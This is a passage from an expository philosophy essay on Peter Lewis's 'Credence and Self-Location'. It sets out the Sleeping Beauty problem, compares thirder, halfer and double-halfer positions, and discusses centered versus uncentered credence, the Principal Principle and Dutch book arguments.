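# Peter J. Lewis's "Credence and Self-Location" on Sleeping Beauty and Everettian branching

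## What is the Sleeping Beauty problem, and which principles does it bring into conflict?

In *Credence and self-location*, Peter Lewis (2009) discusses Sleeping Beauty, the subject of a well-known thought experiment about a coin toss and memory loss. He argues that she should believe to degree 1/2 that the coin landed heads, but only to degree 1/3 that the coin landed heads and today is Monday, although she is certain that these two claims are either both true or both false.

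That is an odd pair of numbers. Almost everyone else who has written about the problem would give her a single number for both claims, and the usual dispute is over whether it should be 1/2 or 1/3. Philosophers care about the answer because each choice seems to break some rule of rational belief that they would like to keep. Peter Lewis's paper, which the journal *Synthese* published in 2010, offers the two numbers as a way of keeping all the rules at once. (The standard word for a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1, is credence.)

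### The experiment

On Sunday, researchers explain the procedure to Beauty, a perfectly rational thinker, and put her to sleep. They will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that returns her beliefs to their Sunday state, so she can't tell a Monday waking from a Tuesday one. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

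The puzzle is well known in philosophy largely because of Adam Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), which credits the name to Robert Stalnaker and the earliest examples of this kind to unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Elga begins with two answers that both look obvious. The first is that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2, because she was sure on Sunday that the coin was fair and has learned nothing since, having known all along that she would wake. The second is 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment a thousand times, there would be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, which suggests that her credence in heads should be the fraction of wakings that follow heads. People who accept 1/3 are called thirders, and people who accept 1/2 are called halfers.

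Whatever the answer, Beauty knows on waking that she is in one of three situations:

- H1: the coin landed heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin landed tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday.

Heads and Tuesday drops out, because she would be asleep.

### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about one's place in it

In both T1 and T2, the coin landed tails and Beauty wakes twice; they differ only in which waking is happening now. Philosophers therefore distinguish uncentered from centered propositions. An uncentered proposition is a claim about what the world is like, such as "the coin landed heads" (H). The truth of a centered proposition, such as "today is Monday", also depends on who the believer is or what time it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates the difference with a person who can draw the whole map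 but doesn't know where to put the "you are here" arrow.

Most of the debate uses a framework from David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). He imagines two gods who know every uncentered truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Each lacks knowledge that no further fact about the world would supply, so beliefs can't all be beliefs in uncentered propositions.

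David Lewis's remedy was to treat every belief as a belief about oneself. To believe that the coin landed heads is to believe that one inhabits a world where it landed heads. To believe that it is Monday is to believe that one is at a Monday. Both beliefs ascribe a property to the believer, and the belief about the coin differs only in that either everyone in a given world has the property or nobody does. The idea is easier to use in terms of centered worlds, which are possible worlds with one individual and one time marked. A centered proposition is a set of centered worlds, and an uncentered proposition is the special case that includes every centered world located in the worlds where it is true. H becomes the set of every individual at every moment in every world where the coin landed heads.

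If uncentered propositions are a kind of centered proposition, H and H1 must get the same credence when Beauty wakes. Credence in a set of centered worlds is the sum of the credences in its members, and the only heads possibilities left to her are Monday ones, so H and H1 cover the same live possibilities. Elga relies on this equality. Because Beauty is certain that she is in H1 if and only if the coin landed heads, finding her credence in H1 solves the problem. Peter Lewis denies that uncentered propositions are a kind of centered proposition, and he considers this the real lesson of the case.

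### Three principles

Conditionalization is the rule that a person who learns E, and nothing else, should set their new credence in A equal to their old credence in A given E. For example, a traveler who is 60% confident that a flight will be late if it snows should be 60% confident of a delay after seeing snow.

According to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, anyone who is certain that they will rationally have a particular credence later should have it now. For example, someone who is sure that tomorrow they will be 70% confident that a friend has moved abroad, without having gained new information or lapsed in rationality, should be 70% confident today.

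The Principal Principle links credence to objective chance. David Lewis introduces it in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* with the example of someone who is certain that a coin is fair. That person should be 50% confident of heads even after learning that the coin fell heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, as long as they remain certain it is fair. In symbols, C(A | XE) = x, where C is a reasonable initial credence function, X is the proposition that the chance of A is x, and E is any "admissible" evidence compatible with X. Admissible evidence bears on the outcome only through the outcome's chance. Testimony from a witness who saw the coin land is inadmissible, and a person who trusts the witness should no longer be 50% confident of heads.

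Of the three principles, Conditionalization has some trouble with centered beliefs even outside the Sleeping Beauty problem. David Lewis had expected that replacing worlds with centered worlds would change very little in the theory of rational belief. But Christopher Meacham (2008) points out in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs* that Conditionalization makes certainties permanent. Someone who looks at an accurate clock and becomes certain that it is 9 am would have to remain certain of it at 9:01. Everyone in the debate therefore needs a more careful rule for beliefs about the time, and they disagree partly about which rule to use.

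### Elga's argument for 1/3

Elga reaches 1/3 by comparing the three situations in pairs, and he uses no bets or long-run frequencies to do it.

Suppose Beauty wakes and then learns that the coin landed tails. She now knows that she is in T1 or T2. The two feel exactly alike, and the same uncentered propositions are true in both, so even a very weak principle of indifference gives them equal credence. Her credences after learning tails should match her earlier credences conditional on tails. Hence P(T1) = P(T2) when she wakes, before she learns anything about the coin.

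Now suppose that she learned instead that it is Monday, leaving H1 and T1. Elga points out that the researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could toss it after that waking instead of on Sunday, and the timing shouldn't affect her credence. Her credence in H1, once she knows that it is Monday, is then her credence that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads, which should be 1/2. By the same reasoning about conditional credence, P(H1) = P(T1). The three credences are equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/3.

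Elga acknowledges that Beauty's credence in heads goes from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has learned nothing that rules out any possible world and the drug has not yet affected her memory. She can foresee this change on Sunday and still keeps her credence at 1/2, which is a counterexample to Reflection. He explains the change by saying that her position in time has become relevant to whether the coin landed heads. When she wakes, her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is the average of the two, weighted by her credence in each day: (2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3.

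### David Lewis's reply

David Lewis answered Elga in 2001. He agreed that T1 and T2 deserve equal credence, but he started from a different fixed point. Only new relevant evidence can change a rational credence, and Beauty, he held, has none on waking that bears on the coin. So she stays at 1/2 for heads, and the other half splits into 1/4 for T1 and 1/4 for T2. When she then learns that it is Monday, T2 drops out, and Conditionalization gives

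P(H1 | H1 or T1) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

Elga and David Lewis agree that learning it is Monday must raise Beauty's credence in heads, because it rules out a tails possibility and no heads possibility. They disagree about whether the coin's fairness requires her credence in heads to be 1/2 before or after she learns this. Elga says after, and infers that her earlier credence should be 1/3, whereas David Lewis says before, and infers that it should rise to 2/3.

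David Lewis's position appears to conflict with his own Principal Principle. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night and tell Beauty that it is Monday, she ends up 2/3 confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. Lewis replied that the news that it is Monday is inadmissible because it is evidence about the future, namely that she is not yet in it. Lennart Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, reports that many philosophers find the 2/3 implausible while granting that the position is coherent. The position is also hard to reconcile with Reflection, in the form that Elga used. If the researchers always tell Beauty the day on Monday, she can foresee on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 2/3, and the news rules out no possible world.

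### The double halfers

Some halfers reject the credence of 2/3 and hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. They must therefore deny that ruling out T2 should shift any credence from tails to heads.

Meacham proposes a rule with this effect. A person first sets her credences in whole worlds, changing them only when the evidence eliminates a world, and then divides each world's credence among the positions in it that remain possible. In his example, a person divides her credence equally between worlds A and B, and equally between two possible positions in each. She then learns that one of the positions in A is not hers. If she rescales the remaining three, as in ordinary updating, her credence in A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Under Meacham's rule it stays at 1/2, because A is still possible. When Beauty wakes, the rule gives 1/2 to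 H1 and 1/4 each to T1 and T2 (if T1 and T2 start out equal). When she learns that it is Monday, the rule moves T2's credence to T1, leaving H1 at 1/2.

This view conflicts with Conditionalization. Before Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads given that it is Monday is 2/3, as it is for David Lewis, but when she learns that it is Monday, she adopts 1/2. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Nick Bostrom (2007) defends a "hybrid" of the 1/2 and 1/3 views that appears to break the rule in this way, though he argues that the conflict disappears when we look more closely at how conditionalizing works with centered evidence.

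| Position | Credence in heads on waking | Credence in heads after learning it is Monday | Principle under strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder (Elga) | 1/3 | 1/2 | Conditionalization and Reflection, on waking |
| Halfer (David Lewis) | 1/2 | 2/3 | Principal Principle, after the news |
| Double halfer (Meacham, Bostrom) | 1/2 | 1/2 | Conditionalization, on learning the day |

### Who holds these positions now

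Most published positions are thirder ones, according to Ackermans, who lists Elga, Cian Dorr, Terence Horgan and Michael Titelbaum as thirders and Meacham, Bostrom and Joel Pust as double halfers. David Lewis's view has fewer defenders, notably Darren Bradley and, since 2025, Wolfgang Schwarz.

Schwarz's defense has Beauty choose, on Sunday, the updating rule that will make her later credences as accurate as possible on average across her wakings. The rule gives heads a credence of 1/2 when she wakes and 2/3 after she learns that it is Monday. But in Schwarz's version, the researchers erase her Monday memory only if the coin lands tails. Ackermans calculates that the same rule gives a waking credence of 1/3 in David Lewis's version, where they erase that memory either way, and 3/7 in Elga's, where they also erase her Tuesday memory. These versions differ only in what Beauty remembers on Wednesday,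 which hardly seems relevant to her credence on Monday. Ackermans shows that a revised rule restores 1/2 in all three versions, but argues that a further plausible revision would force the rule's supporters to give up that answer.

Ackermans also gives a new argument against David Lewis's position. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, before any waking. By David Lewis's reasoning, her credence in heads during the dream is still 1/2. But in the dream she can't rule out heads and Tuesday, so that 1/2 is split between Monday and Tuesday, and her credence in H1 (heads and Monday) is some x below 1/2. Waking rules out heads and Tuesday. Conditionalization then puts her credence in heads at x / (x + 1/2), which is less than 1/2. If she divided her dreaming credence evenly between the days, x is 1/4 and the result is 1/3. A follower of David Lewis can object that the original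 Beauty doesn't dream, but would then have to explain why an uneventful dream should affect her credence in heads.

Philosophers at large are much less committed to any answer. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 27.74% of the 429 people who answered the question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned toward one-third, 18.65% chose one-half, and 53.61% gave some other response. Another 702 skipped it or were not familiar enough with the problem. The question was only about Beauty's credence in heads on waking, so Peter Lewis's answer would put him with the halfers.

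## How does Peter Lewis reach 1/2 for heads and 1/3 for heads and Monday?

In David Lewis's framework, H (heads) and H1 (heads and Monday) cover the same possibilities still open to Beauty once she wakes, so she can't give them different credences. Peter Lewis blames that framework for the whole dispute. He writes that both thirders and halfers assumed without question that an uncentered proposition is just a special kind of centered proposition.

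His abstract states this diagnosis and the two credences, but the steps between them need some reconstruction. Luna's *Sleeping Beauty* helps, because it briefly describes Peter Lewis's argument and defends a similar view.

### Two separate questions

David Lewis's example of the two gods shows that some beliefs are not beliefs in uncentered propositions. David Lewis went further and treated all beliefs as beliefs in centered propositions, so that every belief would have the same kind of object. The example doesn't require this step, and according to Luna, Peter Lewis rejects it because he thinks centered and uncentered worlds can't be merged into one class.

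Beauty then has two questions when she wakes. She divides her credence between a heads world and a tails world about what the world is like, and among H1, T1 and T2 about where she is. If H is a claim only about worlds, her credence in it isn't a sum of credences in centered worlds, and it can differ from her credence in H1.

The two credences also can't be combined in one calculation. If Beauty gives heads 1/2 and splits the tails half evenly between the days, her credence that today is Monday is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If she gives each of the three situations 1/3, it is 2/3. Luna concludes that the first calculation mixes two kinds of possibility, whereas most people would conclude that one of these assignments is wrong.

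### Keeping the three principles

Beauty knows that the chance of heads is 1/2, so by the Principal Principle her credence in heads (H) on waking is 1/2. Her credence on Sunday was also 1/2, and she foresaw then that it would be 1/2 on waking, so Reflection holds.

Conditionalization requires a little more care, because on waking Beauty does learn that she is awake now. The natural reconstruction is that only uncentered information bears on an uncentered claim. The uncentered information here is that she wakes at least once during the experiment, and she was already certain of that.

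"Retaining" the principles must mean retaining them for uncentered claims, at least from one day to the next. On Sunday Beauty is certain that it isn't Monday, so her credence in H1 is 0, and conditionalizing can't turn 0 into 1/3. Reflection also fails for claims about the date. In an ordinary week, a person is sure on Sunday that tomorrow they will rationally believe "today is Monday", but they shouldn't believe it on Sunday. These failures don't depend on the coin or the drug, and every party to the debate faces them, so they don't count against Peter Lewis in particular.

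The credence of 1/3 in H1 is harder to derive. Luna thinks Elga's argument shows that H1, T1 and T2 deserve equal credence, provided every term in it refers to a centered proposition. Beauty treats T1 and T2 alike because she can't distinguish them. But to equate H1 with T1, Elga argued that once Beauty knows it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, and therefore so should her credence in H1. This last step relies on the link between H and H1 that Peter Lewis has just rejected.

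He needs something to replace it. He could say that the link holds whenever each possible world contains only one position that Beauty might occupy, which is true once she knows the day. Or he could count wakings, as Luna does. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, each of the three situations would make up about a third of the wakings, and Luna uses that frequency as the probability of being in each. Both options give 1/3.

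### What happens when Beauty learns that it is Monday

Now suppose the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday. T2 drops out, and conditionalizing on the centered news gives

P(H1 | H1 or T1) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2.

Her credence in H stays at 1/2 because the corresponding uncentered news is that she wakes on Monday, which she has known since Sunday. Luna explicitly endorses this update, and it follows naturally from Peter Lewis's two starting credences.

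| Position | H on waking | H1 on waking | H after the news | H1 after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Halfer (David Lewis) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Peter Lewis | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Peter Lewis agrees with the double halfers about H and with the thirders about H1. This combination avoids the problems each view has. Double halfers have to violate Conditionalization when Beauty learns that it is Monday, but on Peter Lewis's view her credence in H1 conditional on Monday is already 1/2, so conditionalizing gives the right result. He also doesn't need David Lewis's claim that this news is inadmissible evidence about a future toss. The credences in H and H1 differ only while Beauty is unsure of the day.

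This reasoning works only if the Principal Principle fixes Beauty's credence in H but not her credence in H1, and if there is some reason to treat H1, T1 and T2 equally.

### Does the Principal Principle apply to centered claims?

Wilhelm, in *Centering the Principal Principle* (2021), argues that the principle needs a centered version, because the ordinary one leads to absurdity. In his example, Susie takes Beauty's place, and the researchers toss the coin on Monday evening, after telling her what day it is. If she matches her credence in heads to the known chance throughout, it is 1/2 before the news and 1/2 after it, so her earlier credence in heads given Monday is also 1/2. She knows that heads and Tuesday is impossible, which makes her credence in "heads and Monday" equal to her credence in heads. Hence

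1/2 = P(heads | Monday) = P(heads and Monday) / P(Monday) = (1/2) / P(Monday),

and P(Monday) = 1. Susie would have to be certain on waking that it is Monday, even though a Tuesday waking would feel exactly the same. Wilhelm considers this obviously irrational.

His solution is to let centered propositions have objective chances, which can vary from one person to another. He builds on a theory in which chances are the probabilities in the best summary of everything that happens, one that is simple, informative and a good fit to the facts. He imagines a world where everyone goes through Susie's experiment every week. About two thirds of the wakings at which people don't know the day are on Monday, so a good summary would include a 2/3 chance that it is Monday. The coin lands heads in half of those Monday cases. When Susie wakes, her centered chance of heads is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, while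 the uncentered chance remains 1/2.

These are Peter Lewis's two numbers, although Wilhelm calls himself a thirder and doesn't discuss Peter Lewis. But I don't think Wilhelm's framework can accommodate both as credences.

Wilhelm models both uncentered and centered heads as sets of centered worlds. By the time Susie wakes, she has ruled out every heads position that belongs to only one of the sets, so her credence in the two would have to be equal. To give uncentered heads 1/2 and centered heads 1/3, Wilhelm would need the separation that Peter Lewis argues for. That separation also blocks the absurd result without centered chances, because the derivation of that result assumes that "heads" and "heads and Monday" get the same credence.

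In *Wilhelm and Lando on centred credence and chance* (2023), Schwarz denies that there was a puzzle to solve. Wilhelm assumes that Susie's credences on waking are her initial credences conditionalized on the complete history of the world up to that moment. But she also has evidence about her own position, such as that she is awake now. If the history leaves this out, it doesn't capture her evidence. If the history includes it, a thirder will say that it is inadmissible, and then the Principal Principle doesn't require a credence of 1/2.

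Schwarz also asks why "the coin lands heads" should count as centered. There is only one coin, and whether it lands heads can't vary from place to place or day to day within a world. He also doesn't see where the 2/3 chance of Monday comes from, since only a seventh of all days are Mondays. Wilhelm is counting a particular kind of waking, so they disagree about which frequency matters. In a 2008 blog post, Schwarz had suggested thinking of chance as an expert who has opinions about what kind of world she lives in but no idea where in it she is. Such an expert would be 1/7 confident that today is Monday, and it would be silly to defer to her after looking at a calendar.

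To get a version of heads that really is centered, Schwarz adds a second toss on Tuesday, with no consequences, and asks about "today's coin". The day and the two results can combine in eight ways, all equally likely initially. Being awake rules out the two in which it is Tuesday and Monday's coin landed heads. Monday's coin lands heads in two of the remaining six, and today's coin does in three. So a thirder's credence in heads is 1/3 for Monday's coin, which is uncentered, and 1/2 for today's coin, which is centered. Wilhelm's proposal reverses these credences.

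In this variant, Peter Lewis's answer gives a credence of 1/2 in heads for both today's coin and Monday's coin. Today's coin lands heads in H1 and in half of T2, which comes to 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. A double halfer who gives T2 a credence of 1/4 gets 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 for today's coin, which is odd for a fair coin that no one has tossed yet. Michael Titelbaum raised this objection to double halfers, and Luna points out that it doesn't apply to a view with separate credences.

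Schwarz's point about inadmissible evidence is more of a problem for Peter Lewis. If a thirder can say that being awake now is inadmissible evidence about the coin, the Principal Principle alone doesn't establish that Beauty's credence in H is 1/2. Peter Lewis can reply that being awake now concerns only her position and so has no bearing on H. But he would then already be assuming that centered and uncentered claims are separate, so he couldn't use the principle as independent support for separating them.

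### Must Beauty treat the three situations equally?

Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about one's position. A person who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has "superficially" self-locating uncertainty. She wakes only once that morning, so each possible time belongs to a different possible world, and facts about how long people sleep can guide her credences. Uncertainty is "purely" self-locating when all the positions belong to the same world. Beauty's uncertainty between T1 and T2 is purely self-locating, whereas H1 and T1 belong to different worlds.

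Adlam argues that no way of dividing credence among positions in a single world is rationally compelling. Part of her case is a practical example in which scientists make five copies of someone, assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each in proportion to her number during a year-long coma. On waking, before she can tell how heavy she is, each copy bets on her own number. If the copies want the most winnings in total, they should all bet on 1, since two of them will win. If they care about winnings in proportion to body mass, they should all bet on 10. The "right" credences therefore depend entirely on whom the copies care about, which rationality doesn't determine.

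Adlam's other argument in *Questioning Self-Location* (2026) concerns the principle of indifference, the rule that similar possibilities deserve equal credence. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who divides the results of a die roll into "one" and "not one" would give "one" a probability of 1/2. The symmetry of the throw supports six equal outcomes instead, and we can check that answer by rolling. But no process assigns Beauty to Monday or Tuesday, so we have no such symmetry to appeal to and nothing to test. Counting wakings, as Luna does, wouldn't persuade Adlam, because it presupposes that each waking should count once.

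Elga has defended indifference with a separate argument. Al and an exact duplicate are asleep when someone tosses a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and then both wake. In a second scenario, only one person wakes, and he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. He should be 10% confident of heads. Elga argues that someone waking in the first scenario should have the same credence in heads conditional on the same information. It follows that he should give equal credence to being Al and being the duplicate. Adlam objects that the extra information in the second scenario removes the purely self-locating uncertainty. If credences about being Al are unconstrained in the first scenario, the conditional credence has no fixed value there, and we can't use the second scenario to set one.

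Part of Adlam's view supports Peter Lewis's position. She argues that purely self-locating information shouldn't change anyone's credences about which world is actual, because it only picks out a position within each world. The news that it is Monday seems to be purely self-locating, since Beauty has a Monday waking in both worlds. That supports keeping her credence in heads at 1/2.

The 1/3 is more vulnerable to Adlam's argument. She allows that there may be a compelling way to distribute credence over whole worlds, after which people may split each world's share among its positions as they like. The heads world has only one position for Beauty, so H1 would get the full 1/2. Adlam sets aside mixed cases like Sleeping Beauty but remarks in a footnote that her thesis seems to favor the double halfers.

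Peter Lewis could accept her point about T1 and T2 without accepting that way of sharing out credence. Let t be the fraction of Beauty's credence in the two tails situations that she puts on Monday, and suppose that she still gives H1 and T1 equal credence. Then

P(H1) = t / (1 + t).

An even split, t = 1/2, gives a credence in H1 of 1/3. If t is 3/4, that credence is 3/7, and if t is 1/4, it is 1/5. Whichever value she chooses, her credence in H1 becomes 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, and her credence in H is 1/2 throughout. So Peter Lewis could give up the exact figure of 1/3 and keep all three principles, as long as H and H1 can have different credences.

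The exception is t = 1, where Beauty is certain on waking that it is Monday. H1 then gets 1/2, as H does, and she can satisfy all three principles with a single number. Wilhelm treats that certainty as absurd, though Schwarz mentions one halfer, Patrick Hawley, who accepts it. If Adlam is right that any consistent split is permissible, the certainty isn't irrational, and Beauty doesn't need two credences.

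## Can it be rational to give different credences to claims known to stand or fall together?

On waking, Beauty is certain that the coin landed heads (H) if and only if she is in the heads-and-Monday situation (H1). So how can she be more confident of H than of H1? Most people accept a rule that forbids this difference, usually without stating it. In Luna's statement of the rule, any rational agent who knows that p is true if and only if q is true has equal credence in both. We can call this the equal-credence principle.

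Within a single probability function, the principle is a theorem. Beauty's credence in H has two parts:

P(H) = P(H and H1) + P(H and not H1).

P(H) is the sum of P(H and H1) and P(H and not H1). The second term is 0, because Beauty knows that the coin can't have landed heads without her being in H1. P(H1) reduces to P(H and H1) in the same way, so the two credences are equal. If she gave H 1/2 and H1 1/3, the extra 1/6 would have to be her credence that the coin landed heads and she is not in H1, which she knows is impossible.

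To let Beauty have different credences in claims she knows stand or fall together, Peter Lewis needs two probability functions, one for self-locating claims and one for claims that are not self-locating. The theorem that equivalent claims have equal probability must not apply across the two functions. Critics can object that this makes Beauty easy to exploit through bets, or that nothing justifies separating the functions.

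### Betting against Beauty

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers individually fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. Many philosophers take vulnerability to a Dutch book as a sign that a person's credences are irrational.

Suppose that at each waking Beauty buys for $1/2 a ticket that pays $1 if H is true, and sells for $1/3 a ticket that pays $1 if H1 is true. The two tickets pay in exactly the same circumstances, so anything she wins on the first she owes on the second, and she loses the $1/6 difference in price at each waking. She therefore loses $1/6 in total after heads, when she wakes once, and $1/3 after tails, when she wakes twice.

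The loss is no longer certain if she can buy only one H ticket per experiment but still sells an H1 ticket at every waking. She still loses 1/6 if the coin lands heads, but if it lands tails, she pays 1/2 once and collects 1/3 twice, so she gains 1/6.

| Terms of the H bet | Beauty's result if heads | Beauty's result if tails |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket at every waking | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| One ticket per experiment | −1/6 | +1/6 |

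So the obvious defense is that 1/2 is a fair price for an H ticket only if she buys it once. If the researchers offer the ticket at every waking, Beauty can expect to make the same choice each time, since she can't tell the wakings apart. She will then hold one ticket after heads and two after tails. At a price of x, someone who is 50% confident of heads breaks even when

(1/2)(1 − x) − (1/2)(2x) = 0,

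which gives x = 1/3. That is also her price for the H1 ticket, so the Dutch book disappears.

Luna reports that Peter Lewis considers a Dutch book argument for the equal-credence principle and rejects its application to Sleeping Beauty. He also denies that Beauty's betting odds should reflect her credence. Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb had already argued in 2006 that she can have a credence of 1/2 in heads while betting as if it were 1/3.

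In a later preprint, *Credence for whom?*, Peter Lewis (2012) returns to the relation between credences and bets. He argues that a person's credences are her own judgments but apply equally to everyone's bets, and that neglecting this has caused trouble in the Sleeping Beauty literature. For example, a friend outside the lab who bets once on the coin has the same stake after heads as after tails, so 1/2 is the right price for the friend. Beauty's lower price would then reflect her double stake after tails.

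This defense requires Beauty to count the bets at both wakings. If she considers only the ticket in front of her, because buying it doesn't affect what she does at any other waking, then a credence of 1/2 makes 1/2 a fair price and she is again open to a Dutch book.

Thirders have a similar problem in reverse. A thirder who counts both bets breaks even when (1/3)(1 − x) = (2/3)(2x), so she will trade H tickets at 1/5. If she buys one on Sunday for 1/2 and sells one at each waking for 1/5, she loses 3/10 after heads and 1/10 after tails. In his blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz credits Joseph Halpern with showing in 2006 that thirders are open to Dutch books, and argues that being vulnerable to one doesn't make Beauty irrational, at least if she is a halfer. Dutch books alone therefore seem to be weak evidence against any position in this debate.

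### Can anyone offer the bet only once?

It is hard to offer Beauty a single bet on H without changing her credences. If she knows that the bookmaker offers the bet only on Mondays, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credences in H and H1 are then both 1/2, so she will no longer sell the H1 ticket for 1/3.

The bookmaker could choose the day at random after tails, picking Monday with probability q and Tuesday with probability 1 − q. But an offer is certain in H1 and less than certain in at least one of the tails situations, so getting one is evidence for H1. If Beauty starts with 1/3 for each situation,

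P(H1 | offer) = (1/3) / (1/3 + q/3 + (1 − q)/3) = 1/2,

whatever q is. Any offer that she knows to be once-only closes the gap between her two credences.

The researchers can avoid this by asking her at every waking whether she wants an H ticket but filling only one order per experiment, so that a second "yes" has no effect. She then learns nothing about the day from being asked, and 1/2 is a fair price. But the researchers could apply the same rule to H1 tickets, and the fair price for those would then be 1/2 as well. If they instead fill every order, the fair price of either ticket is 1/3.

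So Beauty can avoid the Dutch book only if her bets never distinguish H from H1. This makes it hard to say which credence should guide her actions. Suppose that she can pay 40 cents at each waking for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. The ticket looks cheap if her credence is 1/2 and expensive if it is 1/3. To decide, she has to know how many tickets she will end up with. She should refuse whether she starts from 1/2 and counts two tickets after tails, or starts from 1/3 and counts only the present ticket.

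On this reading, the two numbers could be two accounting methods, and a thirder or a halfer could use both while holding a single credence in heads. *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* raises a related worry about such cases, arguing that people who act on their betting odds avoid Dutch books. This suggests that the odds play the role in rational action that we normally assign to credences. The paper also finds problems with basing decision theory on either odds or credences.

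### Two experiments?

Perhaps H and H1 are results of different experiments. Groisman (2008), in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*, argues that "the coin landed heads" doesn't fully define an event until we specify an experimental setup. The probability is 1/2 if the setup is the coin toss, but 1/3 if it is the waking, because the sentence then means "this waking is a heads-waking". Groisman thinks the researchers' question is about the waking, so he agrees with thirders about how Beauty should answer it.

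Lewis illustrates the point with a machine that tosses a fair coin many times, adding one green ball to a box after each heads and two red balls after each tails. The probability that a given toss adds a green ball is 1/2, but the probability that a ball drawn at random from the full box is green is 1/3. These are different events, so they can have different probabilities without paradox.

I don't think this example helps with H and H1, because one of its two events can happen without the other. The 17th toss could add a green ball, and the machine could still draw a red one at the end. The equal-credence principle doesn't apply to such a pair. "This ball is green" does stand or fall with "the toss that supplied this ball landed heads", and both have probability 1/3. Alternatively, the machine could draw a ball after each toss and then empty the box, which is closer to Beauty's single experiment.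 The ball would then be green half the time, so the two probabilities would again agree.

Groisman acknowledges that Beauty's toss and her waking correspond one to one. Luna complains that he never really deals with this correspondence, and adds that in his later work he reasons in line with the equal-credence principle.

### Luna's separate sample spaces

Luna does try to deal with it. A sample space is the set of possible outcomes of an experiment. When a die is rolled, "even and greater than 3" and "either 4 or 6" pick out the same outcomes, so they must have the same probability. For claims about different experiments, this argument works only if the two sample spaces combine into one.

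Claims known to stand or fall together often should get the same credence. In one of Luna's examples, someone tosses a fair coin and draws a card from a box with one card marked "heads" and two marked "tails". We then learn that the coin and the card match. Of the six equally likely combinations, three are matches, and only one of those has heads, so our credence in heads should be 1/3 for both the coin and the card. Learning that they match gives us evidence about the coin, because a match is more likely after tails. Beauty gets no such evidence, because her waking was always going to match the toss.

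Luna then argues that in her case the coin's sample space (heads and tails) can't combine with the sample space of wakings (H1, T1 and T2). Long-run frequencies give P(H) = 1/2 and P(Monday) = 2/3. A heads-waking is certain to be on Monday, while a tails-waking has a probability of 1/2 of being on Monday. Heads and tails start out equally likely, and heads makes Monday twice as likely as tails does, so P(H | Monday) should be 2/3. But Bayes' theorem also gives

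P(H | Monday) = P(Monday | H) × P(H) / P(Monday) = 1 × (1/2) / (2/3) = 3/4.

Luna blames the contradiction on mixing centered and uncentered claims. But the starting figures were already inconsistent, since a credence of 1/2 in heads makes P(Monday) 3/4, not 2/3, when the tails half is split evenly between Monday and Tuesday. With P(Monday) at 3/4, both calculations give 2/3, David Lewis's answer. If we instead keep P(Monday) at 2/3 and lower P(H) to 1/3, both give 1/2, as Luna himself points out.

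So a combined space exists in at least two consistent versions, but no version can contain both of Luna's starting figures. Because the derivation assumes both figures, it gives no reason to think that Beauty should have both.

The independent support has to come from the frequencies. If Beauty said "heads" at every waking, she would be right at a third of the wakings but for half of the tosses. Luna says we should count tosses here, because after tails she gives the same answer to the same question twice. He also argues that waking up doesn't make the toss behind it special. A thirder will reply that Beauty is asking about the toss that led to her present waking, and only a third of wakings follow heads. Both frequencies are real, and we started by asking which one should set her credence in heads. At this point Luna's account seems to me to restate the two credences more than it explains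 them.

Luna also has to explain what "heads and it is Monday" means if the two kinds of claim can't mix. He says that once Beauty combines "heads" with a claim about the day, "heads" comes to mean "I am in a heads-waking". This keeps the arithmetic consistent, but H1 is then no longer H with a date added. Yet Beauty needs to reason from H to H1. If the researchers tell her that the coin landed heads, she should conclude that it is Monday. Luna can allow this, because he thinks the link between the two claims may preserve truth without preserving probability. It is still strange that certainty about H should settle H1 when partial confidence in H doesn't fix her confidence in H1.

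The strangeness grows with the number of wakings. Bostrom describes a version in which Beauty wakes on a million further days after tails. Luna gives heads 1/2 and "this is a heads-waking" 1/1,000,001. Bostrom considers this an advantage over the thirder view, which requires Beauty to be nearly certain of tails. But his Beauty is nearly certain that she is in a tails-waking and yet gives tails only 1/2, which I find at least as hard to accept.

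### Keeping everything in one space

Jessi Cisewski and colleagues (2016) model the whole case in one standard probability space. According to Luna, they describe Beauty's evidence without using "now", as the claim that the exact experiences she is having, including every ache and pain, occur at that hour on Monday or on Tuesday.

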